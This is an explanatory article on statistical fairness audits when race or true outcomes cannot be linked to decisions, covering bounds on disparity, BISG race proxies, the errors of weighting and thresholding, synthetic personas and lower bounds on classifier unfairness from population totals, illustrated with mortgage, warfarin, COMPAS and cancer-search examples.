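Suppose the 900 people in the fourth lender's group B belong to two groups, B and C, with 50 members of each in the first neighbourhood and 400 of each in the second. The table shows five of the possible ways to divide the 1,100 approvals.

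| Approved in A | Approved in B | Approved in C | A − B | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 350 | 50 | −14 points | +53 points |
| 700 | 200 | 200 | +19 | +19 |
| 700 | 50 | 350 | +53 | −14 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | +69 | +91 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | +91 | +69 |

The auditor can prove that at least one of groups B and C has a lower approval rate than A, but can't tell which. B and C together received at most 400 approvals for 900 people, or 44%, while A's rate is at least 64%. If A and B had equal rates, A's lead over C would be at least 38 points. An auditor who reported only the separate range for each disparity would wrongly conclude that parity is possible, because both ranges run from −14 to +91 points and include zero.

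Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate all the combinations of disparities that can occur together. For three groups, these form a region in the plane, with A − B on one axis and A − C on the other. They trace its outline with a support function, which gives the largest weighted sum of the disparities that any joint distribution allows, for whatever weights the auditor chooses. For demographic disparity, finding this sum is a linear programme. Each sum gives a straight line that the region touches but doesn't cross. For example, with a weight of −1 on both disparities, the largest sum is −38 points, so A − B and A − C must add up to at least 38 points.

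Repeating this for many choices of weights gives lines that enclose the region in a polygon. Connecting the points where the lines touch the region gives a second polygon inside it, and the two get closer as the auditor adds lines. Kallus and colleagues recommend reporting the outer polygon because, apart from estimation error, it is certain to contain the true disparities.

True positive rates are harder to handle because the weighted sum now contains several ratios with unknown denominators, and no general method maximises such sums efficiently. Kallus and colleagues get around this by fixing the number of people with a positive outcome in each group. This leaves a linear programme, which the auditor can solve for a grid of such numbers, keeping the largest result. The region may also have dents or gaps that straight lines can't trace. The published outline fills them in, so it can include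 combinations of disparities that no joint distribution produces. If the outline excludes parity, the true region does too, but the outline can include parity even when the true region doesn't.

### A test on mortgage applications

US law makes an exception that lets mortgage lenders record applicants' race. Kallus and colleagues could therefore hide the race column, calculate the bounds and compare them with the true disparities. They used public records of applications in 2011 and 2012 from White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000 a year. Their primary dataset was a random sample of 14,903 applications, and their auxiliary dataset was the full set of records. The records don't include defaults, so the test covered only demographic disparity.

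The proxies tested were the applicant's county, income, and both together. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county hardly improved the prediction. None of the proxies predicted approval well.

The first comparisons were between each racial group and the other two combined. The ranges of possible disparity were all wide and included zero, so the data couldn't rule out parity for any group. Sampling error was small compared with the width of these ranges.

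The joint sets for the White–Black and White–Asian disparities were also large, and the largest came from using income alone. That set shrank when Kallus and colleagues added a smoothness assumption, that applicants with similar incomes and the same decision have similar racial make-up. White applicants then had a higher approval rate than Black applicants or about the same rate, but the size of that gap and the direction of the White–Asian gap remained unclear. They conclude that it is nearly impossible to measure demographic disparity reliably from such data alone.

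Every range contained the true disparity, but this is weak evidence for the method. Sharp bounds must contain the truth if both datasets describe the same population and the estimated shares are accurate, and the design nearly guaranteed both conditions. The sample came from the auxiliary dataset, and the approval rates for each county came from the full records. A real lender would have to rely on its own applicants, who may number only a handful in many counties, and on a census that includes people who never applied.

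In another way, the test was harder than a typical audit. Kallus and colleagues could not test the usual combination of surname and address, because the public records omit surnames and give location only roughly. A county can contain hundreds of thousands of people. Surname and address together predict race better and should give narrower ranges. The mortgage results show that county and income are too weak to settle the question, but they don't show how much an auditor could learn with surnames.

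### A test on warfarin doses

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose varies greatly between patients, and a wrong one can do serious harm. Kallus and colleagues used records of 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the best dose by adjusting it over several weeks. So, unlike a lender, they knew the true outcome for everyone and could study true positive rates.

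They counted a weekly dose above 35 mg as high and fitted a linear regression to predict each patient's best dose. The algorithm recommended a high dose if the prediction was above 35 mg. Its true positive rate is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom it recommended one. They then randomly split the patients in half to form the primary and auxiliary datasets.

The proxies were variants of two genes, the patient's other medications, or both. The genetic variants are unusually good proxies because they help predict both race and the right dose. A lender has nothing comparable. The results were correspondingly clearer:

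| Comparison | Genetic proxies | Genetic and medication proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Asian patients and all others | Lower rate for Asian patients | Lower rate for Asian patients |
| Black patients and all others | Direction unclear | Higher rate for Black patients |
| White and Asian patients | Higher rate for White patients | Higher rate for White patients, with a much clearer size |
| White and Black patients | Direction unclear | Direction unclear |

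Kallus and colleagues showed, without linking any patient's race to a recommendation, that the algorithm was more likely to miss an Asian patient's need for a high dose than another patient's. Using medications alone, they could not tell whether it was more or less likely to miss this need in Black patients than in everyone else, or in White patients than in everyone else.

Black patients had a higher rate than all other patients combined, but their rate could still be above or below that of White patients. The combined group includes Asian patients, whose low rate pulls its average down. An auditor who reported only the comparison with everyone else might lead readers to think that the algorithm served Black patients better than White patients, which the data don't establish.

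Some of the narrowing from adding medications may be due to chance. Each half of the data has fewer than 2,500 patients, and combining genes with medications divides them into many small strata. If a stratum contains only two or three patients, they may all belong to the same group by chance. The proxies then seem to determine race exactly, and the estimated range for that stratum shrinks to a single point that may be wrong.

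## What happens when the missing joint is filled in by proxies or assumptions?

Bounds as wide as the fourth lender's, from 19 to 80 points, are hard to act on. Regulators and companies usually want one number, so they predict each applicant's group and use the predictions in place of the missing records. The result depends on how they make the predictions, and often depends more on how they use them.

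### Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding

The best-known prediction method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which turns a person's surname and address into a probability for each racial or ethnic group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, adopted it for checking loans other than mortgages. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the calculation, which has three main steps:

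1. Look up the surname on a census list that gives the share of people with that name in each of six groups. The list has 151,671 surnames and covers about 90% of the population.
2. Locate the address, and calculate what share of each group's national adult population lives in that area.
3. Multiply the two shares for each group, then divide each product by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

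The CFPB's example is a person named Smith in California. A real calculation would use a much smaller area than a state.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
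| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

About 12% of American adults live in California, but only 6% of Black adults do, so learning that someone named Smith lives there lowers the probability that they are Black from 22% to 17%.

This calculation already fills in a missing joint distribution. One census table has surnames and groups, another has areas and groups, and BISG joins them by assuming that surname and address are independent within each group. The CFPB notes that the probabilities would be wrong if, for example, Black people named Jones favoured a certain neighbourhood more than both Black people in general and other people named Jones did.

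The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications with known race. When a Black applicant was paired at random with an applicant from another group, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the figure was only 68%. Even for Black applicants, whom BISG ranked well, the probabilities added up to 14,262 people, 20% more than the actual 11,871, probably because mortgage applicants differ from the general population.

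### Two ways to use the probabilities

An auditor can assign each person to their most likely group and then compare approval rates. A stricter version assigns people only if their probability of belonging to a group passes a threshold, such as 80%, and leaves out everyone else. In the CFPB's test with an 80% threshold, the number of applicants classified as Hispanic was 25% lower than the actual number of Hispanic applicants, and 13% of those classified as Hispanic were not.

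The auditor can instead weight each applicant by probability. If an approved applicant has a 90% chance of belonging to group A, the auditor counts 0.9 of an approval for A and 0.1 for B.

In the fourth lender's case, suppose the auditor has only neighbourhood as a proxy. Group A makes up 90% of neighbourhood 1 and 20% of neighbourhood 2, and the approval rates are 80% and 30%. Assigning everyone to their likeliest group puts all of neighbourhood 1 in A and all of neighbourhood 2 in B, so the estimated disparity is 80 − 30 = 50 points. Weighting by the group shares gives 35 points, the same as the neighbourhood model. If the auditor assigned people to a group only when its share reached 85%, nobody would be assigned to group B.

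The error of the weighted estimate follows from the previous section's formula for the disparity, (C + W) / (q(1 − q)). Weighting treats decision and group as independent within each stratum, so it captures C but leaves out W, the average gap between the true cell and the cell that independence would give. Within a stratum, that gap is the covariance between approval and membership of A. Leaving it out gives

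weighted disparity − true disparity = −W / (q(1 − q))

The estimate is therefore too low if members of A tend to do better than their neighbours in B, and too high if they tend to do worse.

Each row below shows one way the fourth lender could have divided its approvals. The lender's file and the census would be the same in every row, so the estimates stay at 35 and 50 points while the true disparity changes.

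| Neighbourhood 1: approved in A, B | Neighbourhood 2: approved in A, B | True disparity | Error of weighting | Error of likeliest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 710, 90 | 40, 260 | 29 points | +6 | +21 |
| 720, 80 | 60, 240 | 35 | 0 | +15 |
| 740, 60 | 75, 225 | 42 | −7 | +8 |
| 780, 20 | 120, 180 | 60 | −24 | −10 |

### What happened with real mortgages

By the mid-2010s, researchers had noticed that audits using predicted race tended to exaggerate disparities, but nobody had explained why. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) derived the errors of both methods and checked them on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The data included the applicants' race, and the proxy was the racial make-up of their census tract, an area smaller than a county.

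Assigning groups by threshold overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The results for Asian applicants were less clear, since threshold estimates could be too high or too low and weighted estimates were only slightly too low.

Chen and colleagues trace the errors from thresholding to two patterns with opposite effects. Black applicants in mostly White areas have higher approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere, and a threshold counts them as White or leaves them out. The people it counts as Black live in areas with low approval rates, which makes the gap look larger. White applicants also tend to be approved more often than their Black neighbours, so counting those neighbours as White lowers the White approval rate and makes the gap look smaller.

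In the mortgage data, the pattern across areas had a larger effect than the pattern within them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The estimate was more accurate at a low threshold only because the two errors happened to cancel more completely, and Chen and colleagues warn against expecting that elsewhere.

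With weighting, the only error comes from differences within areas. Most people in the data lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, so W was positive and the estimate was too low.

### When wrong labels hide a disparity

Errors in predicting people's groups can also make a disparity harder to detect. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, study audits of the algorithms that decide which users see an advertisement. An auditor runs two ads at the same time for the same audience, such as ads for two different jobs, and checks whether one reaches relatively more members of some group. Running them together separates the algorithm's choices from other influences, such as who is online. The platform reports only totals, and few US states publish voter lists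 with race, so auditors in other places have to infer race.

Suppose group A makes up 60% of the people who see one ad and 50% of those who see the other, and the auditor assigns 20% of each group to the wrong group. Group A's measured shares are then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. With 400 viewers per ad, the margin of error for the gap is about 7 points, so the auditor would detect a 10-point gap but not a 6-point one.

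Imana and colleagues propose a correction that models how errors in the targeted audience carry over to the people who see each ad. In simulated ads, with error rates estimated from a real population, the correction detected skew that the uncorrected audit missed. The auditor needs data with known demographics to estimate those rates. If the auditor scales up a measured gap without also scaling up its margin of error, the correction will produce false alarms.

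In this example, wrong labels shrink the gap because they are unrelated to who sees the ad. In the mortgage data, wrong labels were related to approval, since an applicant's address affected both the predicted race and, through local wealth, the chance of getting a loan. An auditor who knows only that a proxy is 80% accurate can't tell whether the estimated gap is too large or too small.

### Can the data choose between assumptions?

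Assuming conditional independence gives the fourth lender a disparity of 35 points. But the observed data are equally probable under any disparity between 19 and 80 points, so no statistical test can distinguish 35 from the other values.

Kallus and colleagues prove that assuming conditional independence leaves just one possible joint distribution, and warn that the assumption is often wrong. Few proxies usually appear in both files, and surname and address are unlikely to account for every connection between a person's race and a lender's decision. Chen and colleagues note that the assumption holds automatically if an algorithm makes the decisions and the proxies include all its inputs. However, a census doesn't have the credit histories that lenders use.

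The opposite assumption fits the fourth lender's data just as well. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, assume that approval is unrelated to the proxies within each racial group. If a and b are the two groups' approval rates, the same in both neighbourhoods, then

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.8

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.3

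The solution is a = 87% and b = 16%, a disparity of 71 points, twice the weighted estimate. This calculation applies Goodman's constancy assumption to lending. With more than two strata, auditors can estimate a and b by regressing approval on the predicted group probabilities.

Fisher and colleagues, who work at the fair-lending company Stratyfy, consider weighting unsound in most lending audits because race is linked to approval through economic differences that surname and address don't capture. Their own assumption is also doubtful when address is used, since people of the same race are richer in some places than in others. They cite a simulation in which the regression worked when a lender charged an extra fee based on race itself, but failed when the fee depended on the income of the applicant's neighbourhood. They therefore suggest using surname alone, although this makes the estimates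 less precise. The assumption could still fail if, for instance, Asian applicants with Indian surnames had higher incomes than those with Vietnamese surnames.

They tested their approach on partly synthetic data built from 2023 mortgage records in Los Angeles. The typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates fell from 10.6 percentage points with weighting to 2.2 with their approach. The new assumption may explain only part of that improvement, because they also replaced the standard race probabilities with ones that took income into account.

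McCartan and the US Treasury's Robin Fisher developed a related method called BIRDiE, which also relies on surnames being unrelated to the outcome within each racial group. On North Carolina voter records, where race is known, it cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. They then applied it to US tax records to estimate how the benefit of the mortgage interest deduction differs by race.

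These tests show that surname-based assumptions can work well for particular outcomes and places, but not that they hold for a lender whose applicants' race nobody has recorded.

### The case for using proxies anyway

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally, a large car lender, to pay $80 million to borrowers harmed by discriminatory loan pricing, as part of a $98 million settlement. The analysis relied on BISG. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee called it "junk science" in a staff report, and critics pointed to studies in which BISG had exaggerated known disparities in mortgage lending. In 2018 Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on such car loans.

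The strongest argument for proxies is that without them there is often no evidence. Data on car loans generally don't include borrowers' race, as the Chicago Fed notes, so a regulator could hardly look for racial gaps in such lending without predicting race. The CFPB said statistical analysis was only one factor in its reviews. Companies also use proxies. After a settlement with the Justice Department in 2022, Meta built a system that uses BISG to estimate and adjust the racial make-up of the audience for housing, job and credit ads.

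Kallus and colleagues object to any single estimate of a disparity that the data don't identify, because anyone who rejects the assumption behind the estimate can challenge the conclusion. The Ally case is an example, because the CFPB's report explains how the agency calculated probabilities but not how it turned them into disparities. According to Fisher and colleagues, another researcher assumed that the agency used them in a regression. For the fourth lender, the same probabilities give 71 points by regression and 35 by weighting. Knowing that an estimate used BISG therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is too high or too low. The mortgage studies of thresholds don't answer this question for Ally either, because the CFPB used the probabilities directly.

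These assumptions matter less when a regulator is deciding which lender to investigate, because it can tolerate a large error and check the result against loan files and interviews. They matter more for compensation, which depends on the size of the disparity, the quantity they affect most. A weighted estimate could support a claim that the disparity is at least a certain size if there were good outside evidence that the favoured group also does better within each stratum, which the proxies and decisions alone can't show.

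### Averaging every table that fits

Ramineni and colleagues get a single number without choosing between these assumptions. They calculate the disparity for every joint distribution on a fine grid that matches the totals, then report the average and the range. The average also rests on an assumption, that all feasible tables are equally likely. For the fourth lender, it would be 49 points, the midpoint of the bounds.

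They tested the method by drawing 1,000 random joint distributions of three yes-or-no variables, each with a random decision model. For each distribution, they gave the method two tables that shared a variable, once without distortion and 24 times with it, for a total of 25,000 scenarios.

| | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the average, demographic disparity | −0.002 | 0.151 |
| Width of the range, demographic disparity | 0.569 | 0.302 |
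| Error of the average, ratio of rates | −0.010 | 0.410 |
| Width of the range, ratio of rates | 1.828 | 3.211 |

Ramineni and colleagues conclude that the average is a reasonably accurate estimate in most cases. The near-zero mean error only weakly supports this, because it could result solely from how they drew the true distributions. They used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities, but don't report its settings. If those settings made every joint distribution equally likely, the average over feasible tables would equal the expected true disparity for any given totals. Errors in individual scenarios would then cancel out over many draws, however large they were.

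Someone who always answered "no disparity" would also have a mean error near zero, because swapping the names of the two groups reverses the sign of the disparity, and both versions are equally likely under such a distribution. Real lenders are not drawn at random from such a distribution.

The spread is more informative. If it is a standard deviation, the estimate typically missed by about 15 points. If the truth were equally likely to be anywhere in a range 57 points wide, guessing the midpoint would give errors with a standard deviation of 16 points. The average therefore did about as well as guessing the midpoint of the bounds, and for demographic disparity it essentially is that midpoint.

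The loose lower limits in the appendix could also have let impossible tables into the average. For the 500 manual workers in the savings example, the printed formula gives a minimum of 0 people in group B with low savings, but the correct minimum is 150. A table with 0 would need −150 people in group A with high savings.

These impossible tables probably didn't affect the results. Ramineni and colleagues report an average of 5,951 feasible tables out of the grid's 10,000 per scenario, so their program seems to have removed the rest. If every joint distribution was equally likely and the program dropped each table with a negative cell, about 5,970 would remain on average. The close match also suggests that they used the Dirichlet distribution that makes the small mean error automatic.

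Their tests on real records are more useful. They split datasets into two files, filled in the missing joint distribution in two ways, and compared the resulting ratio of favourable decisions with the true one. One method assumes conditional independence given the variable the files shared. The other, latent naïve Bayes, assumes that people fall into hidden classes within which all variables are independent.

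| Dataset and groups compared | Error with conditional independence | Error with latent naïve Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (US criminal defendants), by race | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Adult (US census records), by sex | 0.047 | 0.162 |
| German Credit, by sex | 0.178 | 0.190 |

The conditional independence assumption was almost exactly right for COMPAS, where the files shared a risk score, but off by 0.178 for German Credit, where they shared housing status. An auditor with only the separate files could not have known whether the assumption was accurate.

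For a simplified version of the Adult data with three yes-or-no variables, every feasible ratio was below 0.8. An auditor could therefore have found, without filling in the missing joint distribution, that the model would fail a four-fifths test.

### Synthetic people

After filling in a joint distribution, someone can draw complete artificial records from it. Ramineni and colleagues do this in a companion paper, so that a bank could test its model on synthetic applicants who each have savings, an occupation and a race. On the Adult data, the synthetic records closely reproduced the relationship between sex and income. But each record looks as complete as a real one, so a user can easily forget that nobody observed a person's race and savings together.

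Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, shows what can go wrong in a published dataset. In April 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released profiles of one million synthetic Korean adults, with ages, jobs, education and written life stories, and cited official statistics as a source. Researchers use such personas in place of survey respondents and to test language models. The ages, sexes and provinces in NVIDIA's dataset match the official marginals closely, with an average error of 0.06 percentage points for the provinces. According to the documentation, however, sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently, with no interactions.

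Bae compared the personas with official tables that show such variables together:

| | Personas | Official data |
|---|---|---|
| Women among plant and machine operators | 29% | 10% |
| Women among managers | 40% | 19% |
| Women among clerical workers | 41% | 53% |
| Engineering graduates working as plant and machine operators | 4% | 18% |
| Education graduates in professional jobs | 40% | 83% |

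Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.209 for sex and occupation among the personas and 0.362 in the official data, so the personas keep some of the real association but lose much of it. The personas are even less accurate on military service. Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of Korean men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty because of conscription, but only 1.1% of the male personas aged 19 to 25 are on active duty.

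Some of these gaps have other explanations. The figures on graduates come from a 2018 survey of recent university graduates, while the personas include graduates of all ages, but restricting the personas to young graduates did not shrink the main gaps. The result for sex and occupation depends partly on how one sorts free-text job titles into official categories. With hand-checked categories, the personas narrowly passed Bae's test for a lost association, but women were still heavily over-represented in male-dominated jobs.

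However, first names vary with birth year and sex, and marital status varies with sex, much as they do in Korea. The documentation doesn't list either set of variables as independent.

The weakened link between sex and occupation matters most for a fairness audit. Suppose an employer's hiring model favours applicants who have worked as plant or machine operators. In Korea that would mostly benefit men, but nearly a third of the personas with such jobs are women, so a test on the personas would understate the model's disparity between the sexes.

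## What can an audit say when groups are known but errors are not?

Suppose a US health insurer uses an unpublished method to flag people as at risk of diabetes. It publishes how many people it flagged in each state, and government agencies publish how common the disease is there, but nobody outside the company can check whether it flagged the right people. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) uses this example to introduce the reverse of the fourth lender's problem. The auditor knows the totals for each group, here a state, but can't link predictions to true outcomes.

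For each group, write r for the share of people who are truly positive and p for the share the classifier predicts to be positive. What the auditor lacks is the group's confusion matrix, the two-by-two table of predictions against true outcomes. Its one free number is x, the share of people who are both truly positive and predicted positive. By the two-event bounds, x lies between max(0, p + r − 1) and min(p, r), and the error measures follow from it:

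- true positive rate = x / r
- false positive rate, the share of truly negative people predicted positive = (p − x) / (1 − r)
- error, the share of all people with a wrong prediction = p + r − 2x

Sabato and Yom-Tov work through a case with two regions of equal population. The first two rows below give the totals, and the other rows give the ranges that follow from them.

| | Left region | Right region |
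|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 30% | 70% |
| Predicted positive | 50% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 0% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| False positive rate | 29% to 71% | 0% to 100% |
| Error | 20% to 80% | 0% to 60% |

The two totals match exactly in the right region, yet up to 60% of its predictions could be wrong. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) studies models that predict group proportions well. All its bounds on these models' errors about individuals rely on added assumptions about the proportions or the individuals.

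The auditor knows the demographic disparity exactly: the classifier predicts a positive 20 points less often in the left region. But the free numbers of the two regions don't restrict each other, so the true positive rate disparity (left minus right) could be anything from −100 to +43 points. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) gives the identity that connects each group's totals to its error rates:

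p = r × true positive rate + (1 − r) × false positive rate

### Two classifiers with the same totals

Put 1,000 people in each region. If the classifier makes as few errors as the totals allow, the counts are these:

| | Left, truly positive | Left, truly negative | Right, truly positive | Right, truly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 300 | 200 | 700 | 0 |
| Predicted negative | 0 | 500 | 0 | 300 |

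It makes 200 errors among 2,000 people, or 10%. All of them are false positives in the left region, where the false positive rate is 200 / 700 = 29%, compared with zero in the right region.

Now suppose the classifier satisfies equalized odds, the fairness criterion that Sabato and Yom-Tov use, under which every group has the same true positive rate T and the same false positive rate F. The totals then require

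0.3T + 0.7F = 0.5

0.7T + 0.3F = 0.7

The only solution is T = 85% and F = 35%, which gives this table:

| | Left, truly positive | Left, truly negative | Right, truly positive | Right, truly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 255 | 245 | 595 | 105 |
| Predicted negative | 45 | 455 | 105 | 195 |

Here 500 of the 2,000 predictions are wrong, or 25%.

These are Goodman's equations from ecological inference, with truly positive people in place of group A and positive predictions in place of votes. Equal error rates correspond to his constancy assumption, which he needed to get an answer but which an audit is meant to check.

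*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a general limit for two groups with equal error rates. If R is the overall share of truly positive people,

error ≥ min(R, 1 − R) × (1 − gap in predicted positives / gap in true positives)

For the two regions this is 0.5 × (1 − 20/40) = 25%.

### Measuring unfairness as a share of people

Few classifiers have exactly equal error rates across groups, so an auditor needs to measure how far the rates are from equal. Sabato and Yom-Tov suppose that the classifier treats most people according to a baseline pair of error rates, the same for every group, and treats the rest in some other way that can vary by group. They measure unfairness as the smallest possible share of the population treated differently from the baseline, over all choices of baseline. In later work they call this measure Disparate Conditional Prediction.

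In the low-error table, every truly positive person in both regions gets a correct prediction, so only the truly negative people matter. If the baseline false positive rate is zero, the exceptions are the 200 false positives in the left region. If it is 29%, the exceptions are all 300 truly negative people in the right region, because applying the baseline to any of them would produce some false positives and the region has none. The smaller number is 200, so unfairness is 200 / 2,000 = 10%.

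In general, suppose the baseline error rate is a and a group's error rate is b. The smallest share of that group treated differently is

- 1 − b/a, if b is below a
- (b − a) / (1 − a), if b is above a

The auditor calculates this separately for truly positive and truly negative people, weights each share by the number of people it applies to, and adds them up. For each outcome, the best baseline rate is always 0, 1 or the rate of one of the groups, so the auditor has few candidates to try.

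The result is easier to interpret than a long list of differences between 50 states, but it has two upper limits. A baseline with no errors is always allowed, and under it the exceptions are the people with wrong predictions, so unfairness can't exceed the error rate. The largest group's rates are also an allowed baseline, so unfairness can't exceed the share of people outside that group. A classifier that got every prediction wrong for a 2% minority, and none wrong for the majority, would have an unfairness of at most 2%.

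Sabato and Yom-Tov write that unfairness would be high if a rare disease were twice as likely to be wrongly diagnosed in one group as in another, but their formula gives a low value. If two groups are the same size, nearly everyone is healthy, and the false positive rates are 2% and 1%, unfairness is about 0.5%. It becomes large only when they divide it by the number of people who have the disease, as they do in their study of cancer.

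### A lower bound from totals alone

Without the confusion matrices, the auditor can't calculate unfairness, but can find the smallest value that fits the totals. Sabato and Yom-Tov combine it with error in a quantity they call discrepancy:

discrepancy = β × unfairness + (1 − β) × error

The auditor chooses β, between 0 and 1, according to how much worse it is to treat someone unfairly than to get a prediction wrong. With β = 0, the smallest possible discrepancy is the smallest possible error, which is the average over groups of the difference between p and r. With β = 1, it is the smallest possible unfairness.

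For values in between, the calculation has to search over the free number in every group and the two baseline error rates. Three facts make this manageable:

1. Once the baseline is fixed, each group is a separate problem. Its best free number is at an end of its range, or where one of its two error rates equals the baseline's, which leaves at most four values to check.
2. If one baseline rate is fixed, the best value of the other is one of a short list.
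3. The best baseline is therefore either in a finite set of pairs or on one of a few lines, one for each group, that the algorithm searches in small steps.

A plain grid search over both baseline rates could need about 10¹² points for cancers with rates around one in a million. The algorithm finds the minimum to any chosen precision with far fewer points. The bound is sharp up to that precision.

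For the two regions, the minimum at β = 0.6 is 10%, and both tables above attain it. Rearranging gives a limit on every classifier with these totals:

error ≥ 25% − 1.5 × unfairness

If the owner proves that the error is at most 15%, unfairness must be at least 6.7%. If the owner proves that the error rates are equal, the error must be 25%.

### Why more groups help

Each group gives one equation relating T and F. Two groups with different shares of truly positive people give two equations in two unknowns, which always have a solution, although it may not lie between 0% and 100%. A third group's equation may not fit that solution. Suppose two regions give T = 85% and F = 35%, and half the people in a middle region are truly positive. If all three regions had the same error rates, 60% of the middle region's predictions would be positive. If 45% were positive instead, no single pair of rates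 could fit all three regions, and the auditor would have proved that the error rates differ.

With 50 states, the totals will almost never fit one pair of rates exactly, if only because of small inaccuracies in the data, so the size of the smallest possible unfairness is more informative than whether it is zero.

Two groups can still be enough to show that error rates are unequal. If both groups have the same true positive rate T and false positive rate F, the gap between their rates of predicted positives equals the gap between their rates of actual positives multiplied by T − F, which can't exceed 1. So if predictions differ between the groups by more than actual outcomes do, the error rates must be unequal.

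Sabato and Yom-Tov trained classifiers on two datasets where nearly everyone belongs to one of two groups. One classifier, trained on the COMPAS records of US defendants, predicted that 51.6% of Black defendants and 28.2% of White defendants would reoffend, a gap of 23 points. The gap in actual reoffending was 17 points. If the classifier had the same error rates for both groups, the gap in its predictions could not be larger than the gap in actual reoffending, so the totals alone prove that its error rates differ by race.

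They don't show how much the rates differ. In the table below, the reweighted classifiers gave positive cases more weight during training.

| Data and groups | Classifier | True unfairness | Lower bound from totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), by sex | Standard | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Adult, by sex | Reweighted | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Adult, by race | Standard | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Adult, by race | Reweighted | 6.0% | 0.5% |
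| COMPAS, by race | Standard | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| COMPAS, by race | Reweighted | 10.9% | 3.6% |

For the standard Adult classifier, the two equations for women and men imply a false positive rate of about −2%. A rate can't be negative, but this one is so close to zero that a small difference between the groups' rates is enough to fit the totals. The Adult data have five racial groups, but about 95% of the people are Black or White, and the other three groups hardly affect the bound.

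### How close the bound comes with many groups

Sabato and Yom-Tov tested the bound on about 1.1 million records from the 1990 US census, grouping people by the state where they worked. They set up 410 prediction tasks, trained a linear classifier and a decision tree for each, and compared the lower bound on unfairness with the true value. The median bound was 48% of the true unfairness for linear classifiers and 23% for trees. The bound was at least a tenth of the true value for 97% of all classifiers.

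They describe the bound as usually relatively tight when there are many groups. The bound is sharp, but it is often far below the true unfairness. For half the trees, the true unfairness was more than four times the bound, and an auditor with only the totals could not tell which trees those were.

*Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2025) extended the method to predictions with more than two categories. No efficient exact algorithm is known for this case, so the paper gives a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest possible unfairness and uses a local search to find an upper bound. One test used about 3.8 million US births in 2017 and a decision tree that predicted the type of delivery, such as spontaneous or caesarean. With people grouped by who paid for the birth, true unfairness was between 1.7% and 1.9%, but the search found confusion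 matrices with the same totals and unfairness of 0.05%.

### Cancer searches and election polls

The method is meant for cases where nobody has individual records to check. Sabato and Yom-Tov built simple classifiers that labelled Bing users as having a particular cancer if they had typed phrases such as "I have" or "diagnosed with" followed by its name. They compared the share of users labelled in each state with official cancer rates. They dropped eight cancers for which the overall numbers were off by more than a factor of two, which left ten. They divided unfairness and error by each cancer's overall rate, so 12% means 12 people for every 100 with the disease.

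On this scale, unfairness was at least 12% for breast cancer and at least 35% for stomach cancer. If the error was at most 35%, unfairness was at least 18% for thyroid cancer and at least 28% for skin cancer. They concluded that lung cancer was the most promising for further study and that many of the other classifiers were bound to perform poorly.

The bounds require both totals to describe the same people, but here one came from Bing users and the other from state populations. If Bing users in some states are older than other residents, their true cancer rates differ from the official ones and the bounds could be wrong. The bounds are still a reasonable way to discard weak candidates before running a proper validation.

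In a second application, they treated ten polls before the 2016 US presidential election as if each had classified individual voters. The predicted positives were the Democratic share that a poll forecast in each state, and the actual positives were the share in the election result. Later polls were not always more accurate. One of two polls from 6 November could have had a lower error than the other only if its unfairness was above 5%. They suggest that its method may have been more biased. But ordinary sampling error in the state polls could produce the same pattern, because the calculation treats every forecast as exact.

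They also compared each state's cancer deaths with the number expected if diagnosed patients died at the same rate nationwide. Across ten cancers, unfairness measured this way rose with five-year survival (correlation 0.79). They speculate that treatment quality matters more for survivable cancers. Another possible reason is that these cancers cause fewer deaths, which makes state death rates proportionally noisier.

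### Proving unfairness and proving a trade-off

The COMPAS totals prove unfairness, because no confusion matrices with equal error rates fit them. The two-region totals prove only that the classifier can't be both fair and highly accurate, because the table with 25% error fits them and has equal error rates. An auditor who reported the two-region result as a finding of unfairness would be assuming that the classifier is highly accurate, which the totals don't establish.

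The weaker result is still useful for checking an owner's claims. A company with the two-region totals can't truthfully advertise both equal error rates and 85% accuracy. If an auditor independently confirmed the accuracy, the error rates would have to be unequal.

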